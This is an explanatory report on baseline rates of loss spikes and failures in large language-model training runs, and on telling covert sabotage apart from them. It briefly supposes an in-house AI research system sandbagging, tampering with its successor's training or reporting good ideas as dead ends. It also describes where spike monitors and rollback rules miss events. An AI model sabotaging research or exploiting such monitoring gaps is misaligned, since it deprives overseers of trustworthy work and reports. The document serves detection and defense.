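# Natural baselines for AI training failures and the detection of covert interference

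## What counts as a normal training failure and why it matters

Training a large AI model means running a single computation on hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, and it often goes wrong. Chips fail or miscalculate, code contains bugs, the model's measured error jumps for no evident reason, and ideas that worked in small tests fail in large ones. All of this can happen without an attack, but someone who wanted to slow a laboratory down could cause the same kinds of problems and hope the staff blamed bad luck. Whether the staff could tell the difference depends on how well they know what ordinary failures look like.

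### How a training run works

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is one continuous process of fitting them to data, mostly text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that measures how badly these predictions match the actual next token, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

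The work proceeds in steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual from a company that publishes open AI models and software, divides a step into three parts. In the forward pass the model turns a batch of text into predictions, which give the loss. In the backward pass the software computes the gradient, which holds, for every parameter, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. Then the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, adjusts all the parameters slightly. The simplest such rule is

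$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Engineers watch the overall size of $g_t$, the gradient norm, because it can blow up before the loss does. The optimizers in common use, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients, so a bad step leaves traces in the steps after it.

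Hugging Face puts the usual batch size at 4 to 60 million tokens. Meta's first Llama model used about 4 million tokens per batch and 1.4 trillion in total. That is about 350,000 steps, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous one.

To get through this much text, engineers spread each batch over many chips. In the basic arrangement, data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the batch. The chips then average their gradients over the network and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. A wrong gradient from one chip therefore enters the average that every other chip uses. The chips also cannot continue without one another. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) tells users of the machines at Argonne National Laboratory that the whole job fails when any one node (a server with several chips)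 fails.

Engineers protect against this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the training state. A checkpoint holds the parameters, the optimizer's running averages, the step number, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. Foreman measured a 232-gigabyte checkpoint for a model with 20 billion parameters. Training paused for about 24 seconds to write it, and loading it took about a minute. After a crash, the run resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Engineers can also choose to roll a run back when they don't like how the loss has changed.

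Much of this recovery is now automated. On the evening of 23 May 2026, one Argonne job logged its thirty-seventh step and then hung, with no error message and no dead process. After thirty minutes, a watchdog program killed it. A second program searched for an error trace identifying the bad machine, found none, replaced one machine blindly and relaunched the job, which reached step 296 before its time allotment ran out. This is good engineering because it saves an evening of computing, but it also means a run can survive a failure without anyone learning the cause. The programs would have handled a hang caused by a saboteur in the same way.

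### The pipeline around the run, and where it fails

A training run comes late in the research pipeline, the process that leads from an idea to a trained model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company's own team built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The main run took nearly a month on 384 chips and used 11 trillion tokens. Before it, the team ran many ablations, which are short runs, here often of 100 billion tokens, that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The team's rule was to change a working recipe only after a test had shown that the change helped. They used ablations to choose the model's design and the mixture of web text, code and mathematics. During the main run, they tested intermediate checkpoints on benchmarks, because a falling loss alone doesn't prove that a model is getting better at anything.

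Ordinary failures occur at four layers of this pipeline. One is optimization, where training becomes unstable even though no part has broken. When Foreman's group tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model, three different optimizers failed, at steps 5, 9 and 14. The loss still looked flat when the gradient norm went to infinity, then went to infinity itself one step later. Foreman attributes the failures to using a low-precision number format in a model that wide.

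Hardware failures include chips that overheat or die and network links that drop out. Some chips also return wrong results without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Foreman sorts faults by whether a retry clears or reproduces them, and its strongest warning is about faults that leave no error trace while the loss still looks fine.

Software is the third layer, and its failures can look like hardware failures. SmolLM3's throughput, the number of tokens it processed per second, fell steeply within hours of the start of training, and the team suspected hardware. Slow storage explained part of the drop, but sharp drops continued after the team moved the data. They appeared even on a single node, regardless of which one the team tried, and were smaller when the planned run was shorter. The cause was a data-loading program whose index grew with the number of steps.

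Training can also fail because of the research direction, when a team correctly carries out a sensible idea and it doesn't work. A laboratory can lose months this way even when all its machines work properly. For example, earlier research had recommended a training mixture with 25 percent code. The SmolLM3 team tried that, saw English benchmark scores drop significantly, and reduced the share to 10 percent.

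### Baseline and interference

The natural baseline is the rate, kind and spread of failures to expect when nobody is interfering. Covert interference is deliberate degradation of a research pipeline that is meant to look like ordinary failure. This definition excludes missile strikes on data centers, model theft and most backdoors. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which plants hidden behavior in a model that otherwise works. A successful backdoor may add few or no failures to the record.

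A laboratory needs a baseline before it can interpret a failure count. Suppose it counts twelve machine failures in one day. Foreman uses the round figure of one failure per machine per year. On 4,000 machines, that gives an average of eleven failures a day, so twelve is routine. On 1,000 machines, the average is 2.7, and if failures are independent, a day with twelve or more should come about once in ninety years, which is a strong reason to investigate. Now suppose the smaller cluster has a network switch that fails every few months and takes down ten machines each time. One switch failure and two ordinary faults would then explain the twelve failures. The laboratory therefore has to know how failures bunch together as well as their average rate.

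Baselines matter just as much for damage that never stops a run. SmolLM3's loss fell smoothly and its benchmark scores rose, and for about a trillion tokens the logs showed no sign of a problem. The team noticed one only because it had saved checkpoints of its previous model, which had 1.7 billion parameters but had done better at the same point in training than the new 3-billion-parameter model. The new model was too large for one chip, so the software had split its layers over two, and a bug gave both halves the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters. The 3-billion-parameter ablations had run on the same split and had looked reasonable, perhaps because every variant in a comparison had the same flaw. The bug was an accident, but it had the effect a covert attacker would want, since it made the model worse without causing any visible fault.

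### Who might interfere

Banerjee and Aarne regard nation-states as the most likely attackers of AI systems. A government that believes a rival's AI could come to dominate it has a clear motive to attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperation. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in this model, but that result follows from the payoffs Root assigns and is not evidence that anyone has committed sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks the measures China might take against an American project and places cyberattacks on training runs and data centers among the mildest and most likely.

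Insiders don't need to break in, because employees already have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne note that a foreign intelligence service may recruit them, in which case an insider attack is also a state attack. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers.

The remaining candidate is an AI system that does research inside the laboratory. AI companies already use their models to write code and want them to automate AI research itself. A model with goals its developers didn't intend could tamper with the training of its successor. It could also do poor work on purpose, for instance by proposing weak experiments or reporting a good idea as a dead end. Such work would distort decisions about research direction, where unintentional failures are hardest to count.

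Few cases are known. In one, an intern at ByteDance interfered with the company's model training. In another, malware called fast16 tampered with calculations.

### The argument from cover

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states will deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their escalation ladder, which ranks measures from quiet to violent, includes covertly degrading training runs and making GPUs, the chips used for training, fail more often. They think such attacks could stay hidden among ordinary failures because training runs are non-deterministic (the same code and data can give different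 results) and their outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues that covert interference with training would probably achieve little. Developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would plausibly notice interference long before the end. They could then return to the last good checkpoint, so the interference would only delay training.

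For crude damage this seems right. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that if an attacker adds random noise to a model's parameters, the loss will jump, and anyone who compares it with the logged checkpoints will notice. SmolLM3's flaw was harder to deal with. It didn't show in the loss curve, and a rollback couldn't have helped because the flaw had been in every checkpoint from the start, so the team had to restart training. Banerjee and Aarne don't study attacks that introduce bugs or inefficiencies into the training infrastructure, but they call them "quite plausible". MIRI concedes that there could be a delay, and that may be all a covert attacker wants.

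The argument from cover also treats two claims as one: that training varies a great deal by chance, and that a laboratory can't measure that variation well enough to see an attack through it. The first could be true and the second false. Some of the variation can also be removed. Whenever Foreman's group merges outside changes into its training code, which happened 46 times in seven weeks, it runs fifty steps in a deterministic mode and requires the loss, gradient norm and peak memory to match the previous version exactly. Chance contributes nothing in that test, so any difference is meaningful, but it doesn't show whether the change that caused it was an accident.

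Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) have since answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence works whether or not anyone can attribute the sabotage. Even if they are right, a laboratory still has to decide whether to treat a training failure as a repair job or a security incident. It may also face false claims of sabotage. Delaney points out that China could merely claim to have planted malicious code in American training runs, and that the claim might be enough to keep the United States from trusting its own models. A laboratory with a good baseline and good records would have some chance of refuting that claim.

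### What kinds of evidence exist

Published training logs give the most detail, often day by day, and include the engineers' guesses at the time. But they cover few runs, and only from teams willing to disclose their problems. Counts of failures on large clusters give rates across many jobs, but their categories depend on what the monitoring software could recognize, so the counts largely omit faults that raise no error.

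In an experiment, a researcher injects a known fault and records the symptoms, which is the only clean way to link a cause to its signature. The models used are usually much smaller than those a state would care about. Runs that differ only in their random seed measure the noise floor, the spread of results that chance alone produces, but almost nobody can afford to repeat a training run at full scale.

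Case reports of sabotage show what real attackers did and what gave them away, so they cover only attackers who failed to stay hidden. Statistical theory is needed to work out how large an effect must be, and over how many runs, for a test to distinguish it from chance at a tolerable rate of false alarms. That calculation requires a baseline. The logs, counts and repeated runs can provide one only if we assume that nobody was interfering while the engineers collected them, and few of those engineers had any reason to check.

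## What published training logs show about loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss that breaks an otherwise smooth decline. Most spikes last a few steps and leave no visible damage. Sometimes the loss stays high, and the engineers have to restart the run from an earlier checkpoint. A few teams have published enough of their logs to show how many spikes to expect when nobody is known to be interfering.

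### The early logs

Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 992 chips between November 2021 and January 2022, and released the engineers' logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and that engineers cycled out more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate another 70 or more automatic restarts from the difference between those numbers. Foreman lists the OPT figures beside other runs' loss spikes, but they describe hardware failures. The paper discusses jumps in the loss separately and gives no number for them.

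"OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models" describes how the team responded to loss spikes. When the loss kept climbing, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose a checkpoint where the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps tiny gradients from rounding to zero in low-precision arithmetic, was at least 1. The final layer's outputs also had to shrink after that point. They tightened gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, by lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer but switched back when progress stalled, and later moved to a newer version of the training software. Because of these changes, the end of the log describes a different setup from the beginning, so even this unusually full record is awkward to use as a baseline.

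Short summaries of loss spikes are easier to find than logs. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) reports frequent spikes in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 chips for three and a half months. It also reports that spikes in GLM-130B became more frequent as training went on, and that some recovered while others ended in invalid numbers. *COPUS* (2026) cites a count of roughly 20 spikes for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, but the count is hard to use without knowing how large a jump had to be to qualify as a spike. Google's engineers responded by going back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the batch that seemed to have triggered it.

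### A common yardstick

The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi has since published counts that follow a stated rule. *K2-V2* (2025) covers one model with 70 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens of training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and comes with their training logs. Both use the same score for how abnormal the loss is at step $t$:

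$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_t=\operatorname{median}_{s\in W(t)}|y_s-m_s|$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss and $m_t$ is its median over a trailing window $W(t)$, which spans 1 percent of the run (11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million). $\mathrm{MAD}_t$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the loss and its running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations are normally distributed. A step with $z_t$ above 5 counts as a spike. The team uses medians because a few extreme steps barely change them, so one spike doesn't make the next harder to detect.

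In one spike of the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss rose for a single step from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07. The team puts that at about 15 typical fluctuations, which implies a median absolute deviation of about 0.0081:

$$z=\frac{1.07-0.89}{1.4826\times 0.0081}\approx\frac{0.18}{0.012}=15$$

At that noise level, any loss above 0.95 would count as a spike, so a rise of about 7 percent is enough.

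The K2-Horizon runs had hundreds of spikes that crossed the threshold of 5. If the fluctuations had followed a bell curve, only about one step in 3.5 million would have crossed it by chance, and most runs would have had no spikes. Ordinary training therefore produces extreme values far more often than a bell curve predicts, and a laboratory that used a bell curve to calculate its false-alarm rate would often accuse people wrongly.

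### What the K2 team counted

The K2-Horizon team grouped spiking steps into episodes. An episode starts when $z_t$ passes 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row, so a long excursion counts once. The team also searched for spikes in the stretches of training it discarded when it returned to a checkpoint. The 375-billion-parameter model has two rows because the team changed the training data partway through and restarted the step counter.

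| Model | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes erased | Share in first 40% | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
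| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

That makes 977 episodes in the histories that led to the final models and 339 in discarded branches. Counting only the first group, the 36B model had fewer than 3 episodes per 100,000 steps, while the 375B model had about 40 per 100,000 in its first phase.

Some of these runs are close to a controlled comparison. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same batches of text at every step, with the same batch size and peak learning rate, yet the 3.7B model had 225 kept episodes and the 36B model had 30. The data and the learning rate can't explain that gap. The models also differ in design, as the 36B model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized sub-networks. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, though not their learning rate, and had 403 and 100 kept episodes respectively.

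The 7B run was unusual in that the team had to roll it back 43 times, even though it used the same general recipe as the 3.7B and 32B runs and lies between them in size. The deepest rollback discarded more than 22,000 steps, or about 440 billion tokens. A lab that had trained the other two models first would have had some reason to suspect that something was wrong with this run, but it couldn't have determined from the spike counts whether a person was responsible.

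### When the engineers stepped in

A rollback costs computing time, so the K2 team doesn't order one for every spike. The rule in *K2-V2* has two conditions. The loss must stay above a floor for a whole window of steps, which excludes brief jumps, and it must exceed a higher threshold at least once, which excludes a loss that is merely a little high. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a program checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. If ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it returned the run to the last checkpoint at or before the trouble. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, that is

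$$t_{\text{rollback}}=\left\lfloor\frac{t_{\text{spike}}}{250}\right\rfloor\times 250$$

A looser test, which required five steps above 0.95 and one above 0.99, only sent a notification. The one-step jump to 1.07 would have triggered neither test.

The same model also had a much worse spike. At step 84,114 the loss started to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and still hadn't returned to normal at step 84,547, where that branch ended. The team resumed from step 82,001, and this time the loss didn't spike over the same steps.

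Some evidence suggests that ignoring brief spikes is safe. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes about 36,400 steps of further training on biological data, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and reports essentially the same loss on held-out text. The K2 team rolls back wide spikes because it has sometimes seen them hurt the model's later performance on tasks. An attacker would therefore probably achieve little with brief spikes, and spikes wide enough to do damage also set off the monitor.

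The monitor's thresholds are fixed loss values, so a planned change of data can make them useless in the middle of a run. In the last 2,000 steps of phase 1, the loss averaged 0.88, below the monitor's floor of 0.97. After the team changed the data mixture, the loss averaged 1.10 at first and was still at 0.98 when phase 2 ended. An ordinary step in phase 2 could therefore exceed a floor that had indicated trouble in phase 1. The K2 team says the thresholds need retuning whenever the loss range shifts.

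Automatic recovery can also get stuck. In one case, the loss rose to around 18, twenty times its usual level, at about step 199,555. The run restarted from step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue. The team had deliberately set no limit on repeated resumes, because engineers can use repeated failures at one step to identify a suspect checkpoint.

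Forty failures in one spot would look suspicious to anyone who didn't know the history. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with this run, but an attacker who had damaged the checkpoint at step 200,500 could have left a very similar log. The team doesn't count these resumes as rollbacks, because it counts only returns of more than 250 steps. Each failed attempt can still add another episode to the erased total, so the 339 erased episodes are not all independent.

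### One run's timing misdescribes the next

In the K2-V2 run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, and the first 20 percent was especially bad. The team advised others to expect problems early in training. Against that baseline, a late spike would be unusual and worth investigating.

The next generation of models, K2-Horizon, didn't follow the pattern. In the 32B model, the one most like K2-V2, only 52 percent of spike episodes fell in the first 40 percent of the run. An even spread would have put 40 percent there, and the 7B run was close to that at 43 percent. If the team had treated later spikes as suspicious, about 50 of the 32B model's 105 episodes would have raised false alarms.

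The K2 team suspects the learning rate. K2-V2's learning rate fell gradually from early in the run, while the larger K2-Horizon models kept theirs at its peak throughout. The 0.9B model fits this explanation, since it was the only K2-Horizon model whose rate fell, and 91 percent of its episodes came early. The 375B model's later training, mostly at a much lower rate, also fits. It produced 12 episodes in 57,000 steps, and ten of them barely crossed the threshold. But the runs also differed in other ways, including data and size, and the team hasn't tested the explanation by changing the learning rate alone.

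The same team ran both projects on the same kind of machine and scored the spikes with the same formula, so this was a very favorable case for reusing a baseline. If the timing of K2-V2's spikes was still a misleading guide to its successor's, a laboratory shouldn't put much trust in a pattern from someone else's run.

### Little warning from the gradient norm

On its largest model, the K2 team tested how well the gradient norm predicts loss spikes in advance. It estimated the chance that a spike would begin at each step from the norm in earlier steps, controlling for the time since the last spike and the last restart and for the number of recent spikes. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable predictive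 power. The team thinks the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself.

Spikes are too rare for a near doubling of the odds to make a usable alarm. Phase 1 had 267 episodes, counting both kept and erased ones, in at least 210,000 steps, so an episode began at no more than about 0.13 percent of steps. A rise of two standard deviations would multiply the odds by about 3.6 (1.9 for each standard deviation), to just under 0.5 percent, so more than 99 out of 100 alarms triggered by such a rise would be false.

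Results from Marin, a project that trains language models in public, seem to conflict with the K2 result. In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the gradient norm was usually around 0.2, and much higher values often came before a loss spike. Jumps in the size of the optimizer's updates always came before jumps in the gradient norm. The two findings may still be compatible, because Marin doesn't report how many steps of warning it got, and a few steps would fit the K2 result. In Foreman's failed 80-billion-parameter runs, the warning came only one step ahead. Marin also tried clipping large gradients and updates, but the spikes continued. The lack of warning before a spike is therefore not a sign of an outside cause.

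### Other recent runs

The Marin team published its doubts about its loss spikes along with its curves. During the first 70,000 steps, the loss spiked more often than in the team's smaller model or its trials with a larger one, but it recovered each time. When the team posted the curve, experienced people disagreed about whether the spikes were normal. The team recalls that some said the run was doomed and others said privately that it was probably fine.

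The team lowered its clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2 at step 56,400. At about step 72,200 it started capping unusually large updates, then accidentally turned the cap off for a few thousand steps. The loss then made a tiny jump, which the team calls the "Bad Spike", and did not return to its old level. Rebuilding the optimizer's stored averages helped for a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer only delayed the problem. The team then added QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that the model's attention layers compare with each other, and resumed training from the weights at step 80,000. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes stopped.

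A z-score could easily miss the most important part of that event. It measures how far the loss is above its recent median, and if the loss stays slightly too high for long enough, the median rises to the same level.

Some teams report almost no spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) plots the unsmoothed, per-step loss of a run on about 17.6 trillion tokens. The curve leaves out the first steps and the final cooldown, when the learning rate drops further, and shows a single spike. In earlier experiments, the loss sometimes jumped and never recovered, although resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the problem. The team blamed rounding errors in the optimizer, and the jumps didn't come back after it changed the number format for that calculation.

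The same team found an instability that did not show up in the loss. In the deepest layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew enormously while the others stayed normal, yet the loss curve looked the same as in runs where the team had suppressed the growth. The team noticed the problem because it was comparing the largest expert output with the median one. This comparison required a separate logging system, since 4,096 chips produced nearly 6 million messages per step.

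*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports zero loss spikes for a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. That figure excludes earlier attempts. In the first few runs, work became unevenly divided among the experts until some of them collapsed, and the loss stopped improving. The team tried several fixes one at a time, and each worked for a while. Short of time, the team then made six changes at once, which solved the problem but left it unclear which change was responsible. The report describes these failures openly, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would wrongly conclude that healthy projects have no instability.

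Trinity's noise level also changed during the run. Before the last phase, the team introduced a new way of mixing documents into batches, and the step-to-step variance of the loss fell by a factor of 2.4. The data changed at the same time, so the new method may not explain the whole drop. But in a small separate test, the method cut the kurtosis of the gradient norm from 187 to 14.6. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The way documents are mixed can therefore change how many extreme values a run produces.

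A few spikes have simple explanations. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of the run to extremely repetitive text, such as a single token filling a whole sequence. The loss also dipped 16 times in each phase of training, because duplicate documents sat at the same place in each of 16 blocks of data. The team could work this out because it had a record of the data's order. Without one, the evenly spaced dips might have looked deliberate.

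| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Spikes reported | Main interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-V2* | 70B | 12 trillion | mostly in first 40%; histogram without a total | automatic rollback for wide spikes |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 375B (23B active per token) | 15.1 trillion | 154 kept, 222 erased | 40 rollbacks, plus restarts |
| Marin | 32B | 6.4 trillion | many before step 80,000, none after the fix; no count | clipping, skipped updates, then QK-Norm |
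| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 11B active per token | 17.6 trillion | 1 | higher-precision optimizer step, limits on expert outputs |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 400B (13B active per token) | 17 trillion | 0 in the final run | six changes after early runs collapsed |

### Why the counts don't combine

Averaging this table would not give a normal number of spikes per trillion tokens, because the entries don't measure the same thing. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), for example, flags a batch when its loss is more than 7 standard deviations from the mean of a rolling window of 1,000 steps. Unlike a median, a standard deviation grows quickly when the window contains a spike. Suppose the loss jumps to a new level and stays there. Once the steps at that level fill a fraction $p$ of the window, each lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, if the ordinary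 noise is small by comparison. That number drops to 7 when $p$ reaches 2 percent, or 20 steps. The rule would then stop flagging the spike, although a median-based score would continue to flag it. The rule worked for that study because the researchers restored an earlier state as soon as they detected a spike, but it would be a poor way to count wide spikes in an old log.

The published logs are also a selective sample. None of the recent ones comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose training runs would be more likely targets of interference. Most come from teams that were pleased with their finished model, and teams whose projects failed completely have less reason to publish a report. Later summaries also lose detail. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) places the start of the persistent spikes at around 70,000 steps, while Marin's own retrospective shows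 the team already trying to fix them at 56,400.

Discarded branches may distort comparisons the most, because a final loss curve normally includes only the segments that worked. For the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model, such a curve contains 83 spike episodes, while the complete logs contain 267. A laboratory that compared the spike count from its own complete logs with the count from another team's final curve could find about three times as many as expected, even without interference.

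## Experiments on what causes loss spikes

If a laboratory can trace a loss spike to normal training, it doesn't need sabotage to explain the spike. Researchers have looked for ordinary causes by replaying the steps around spikes in large runs and by studying small models that spike in similar ways. They have found several mechanisms that produce spikes without an attack, but nobody knows what share of the spikes in a large run each one explains.

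### Replaying the same data

PaLM's engineers ran the best-known replay in 2022. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* that the engineers went back to a checkpoint from before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike didn't return. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, it was in a different state and still didn't spike, so the text alone couldn't have caused the original spike.

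That result would also fit a chip that miscalculated once, since the error wouldn't recur. To rule this out, engineers have to run the same batches from the same checkpoint and see the spike again. The repeated failures near step 199,555 in *K2-Horizon* come close to this test, because random glitches are very unlikely to hit the same five steps in five of six attempts. After a rollback to an earlier checkpoint got the run past this point, four later resumes at step 199,500 passed it too. If the batches were the same each time, the cause was the old checkpoint combined with those batches. One of the six attempts got through, so the replays can't have been numerically identical.

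Data can still trigger a spike when the model's state makes it vulnerable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, found many long repetitions of short token sequences in the batches where training spiked. But the same repetitive text could cause a spike in a large model and not in a smaller one, or in one data order and not after a reshuffle. It also appeared in batches that didn't spike. After the OLMo 2 team removed documents with 32 or more repetitions and ignored any remaining repetitions when computing the loss, spikes became rarer but didn't disappear. Strange text in a batch, such as the Mellum2 team found, is therefore a likely trigger, but a replay is still needed to learn whether the model's state also mattered.

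### How the optimizer can cause a spike

The most detailed account of that state concerns Adam, the usual optimizer. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, first circulated in June 2025, trace spikes to one of the running averages Adam keeps. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, Adam works as follows:

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,(g_t-m_{t-1})$$

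$$v_t=v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2-v_{t-1})$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

As before, $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate. For each parameter, Adam keeps an average of recent gradients, $m_t$, and an average of recent squared gradients, $v_t$. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both below 1, set how slowly these averages change. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by $\sqrt{v_t}$, a parameter with small recent gradients gets a larger step than its gradient alone would give it.

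A step can be too large for the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Take a model with one parameter and the loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. Plain gradient descent gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor in brackets is below $-1$. Each step then jumps over the minimum and lands farther away than it started. For Adam, the corresponding condition is

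$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{v_t}}>\frac{2}{\eta}$$

The left side is the effective curvature, and it grows when $v_t$ shrinks. With $\lambda=1$ and the usual $\beta_1=0.9$, training becomes unstable once $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ passes 38. Bai and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on this one-parameter loss, and the ratio was close to 38 each time the loss began to spike.

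In one of these runs, with $\beta_2=0.99$, the loss fell steadily at first. The gradients shrank, $v_t$ shrank with them, and the effective curvature rose until it crossed the threshold at step 782. The parameter then began to overshoot and the gradient grew. The new gradients were still tiny compared with the older ones in the average, so $v_t$ kept falling by about 1 percent per step instead of rising and shortening the steps. The steps therefore kept getting larger relative to the gradient. At step 845 the gradient was finally large enough to push $v_t$ back up. The effective curvature then dropped below the threshold and the loss recovered.

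This spike happened without any training data, and the curvature never changed. Plain gradient descent on the same loss converged smoothly. Adam with a much faster-updating average of squared gradients ($\beta_2=0.5$, with $\beta_1=0.6$) produced only small oscillations.

### Tests on larger models

With many parameters, curvature depends on direction, and training can continue normally for a while even if one direction is unstable. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient:

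$$\lambda_{\text{grad}}=\frac{g_t^{\top}\hat H_t\,g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, rescaled for Adam in the same way as $\lambda$ above. In a small network, the largest curvature in any direction passed $2/\eta$ at step 179, but the loss spiked only at step 184, when $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ also passed $2/\eta$. Raising $\varepsilon$ at that moment prevented the spike.

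The next test used a transformer, the standard design for language models, with about 10 million parameters, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, $v_t$ for some of the layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the $\beta_2$ of 0.999. This is a useful sign because it means new gradients were adding almost nothing to the average. The curvature measure was noisy in this model, so the researchers required it to stay above $2/\eta$ for three consecutive steps. This rule matched all seven spikes. Because the rule uses the curvature at the following step, it is better suited to diagnosing a spike afterward than to predicting one.

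In the largest test, the researchers trained a model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. Its loss spiked several times with $\beta_2=0.999$, and less often as they lowered $\beta_2$. They examined one spike closely, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, and found the expected pattern of shrinking gradients in some layers and a curvature above the threshold. Their proof covers only the one-parameter case, and they say the curvature measurements take a great deal of computation for models well above 200 million parameters.

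The same lag explains some spikes that engineers cause themselves. *COPUS* increased the batch size during training and raised the learning rate to match. The average of squared gradients still reflected the old batch size, so the steps were too large until the average caught up. A laboratory can easily recognize these spikes because they come right after a change it made.

Lowering $\beta_2$ does not prevent all loss spikes. Many large runs already use 0.95, at which an old gradient's contribution to $v_t$ halves in about 14 steps, compared with about 700 at 0.999. Molybog and colleagues used 0.95 for all four of their models, and their 546-billion-parameter model still spiked repeatedly. The 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the two smaller models didn't have such spikes.

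Molybog and colleagues give a related explanation, which begins with gradients falling below Adam's $\varepsilon$ (here $10^{-8}$). In their largest model, this happened in some early layers, which then almost stopped changing. Occasionally an unusual batch pushed those layers' gradients back above $\varepsilon$. Adam then made nearly full-sized changes to many parameters at once, which made the next gradients even larger. This would explain why skipping the batch helps even though the batch is harmless at other times. The evidence comes from snapshots of a few runs, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need a similar run with a different optimizer to confirm that Adam is responsible.

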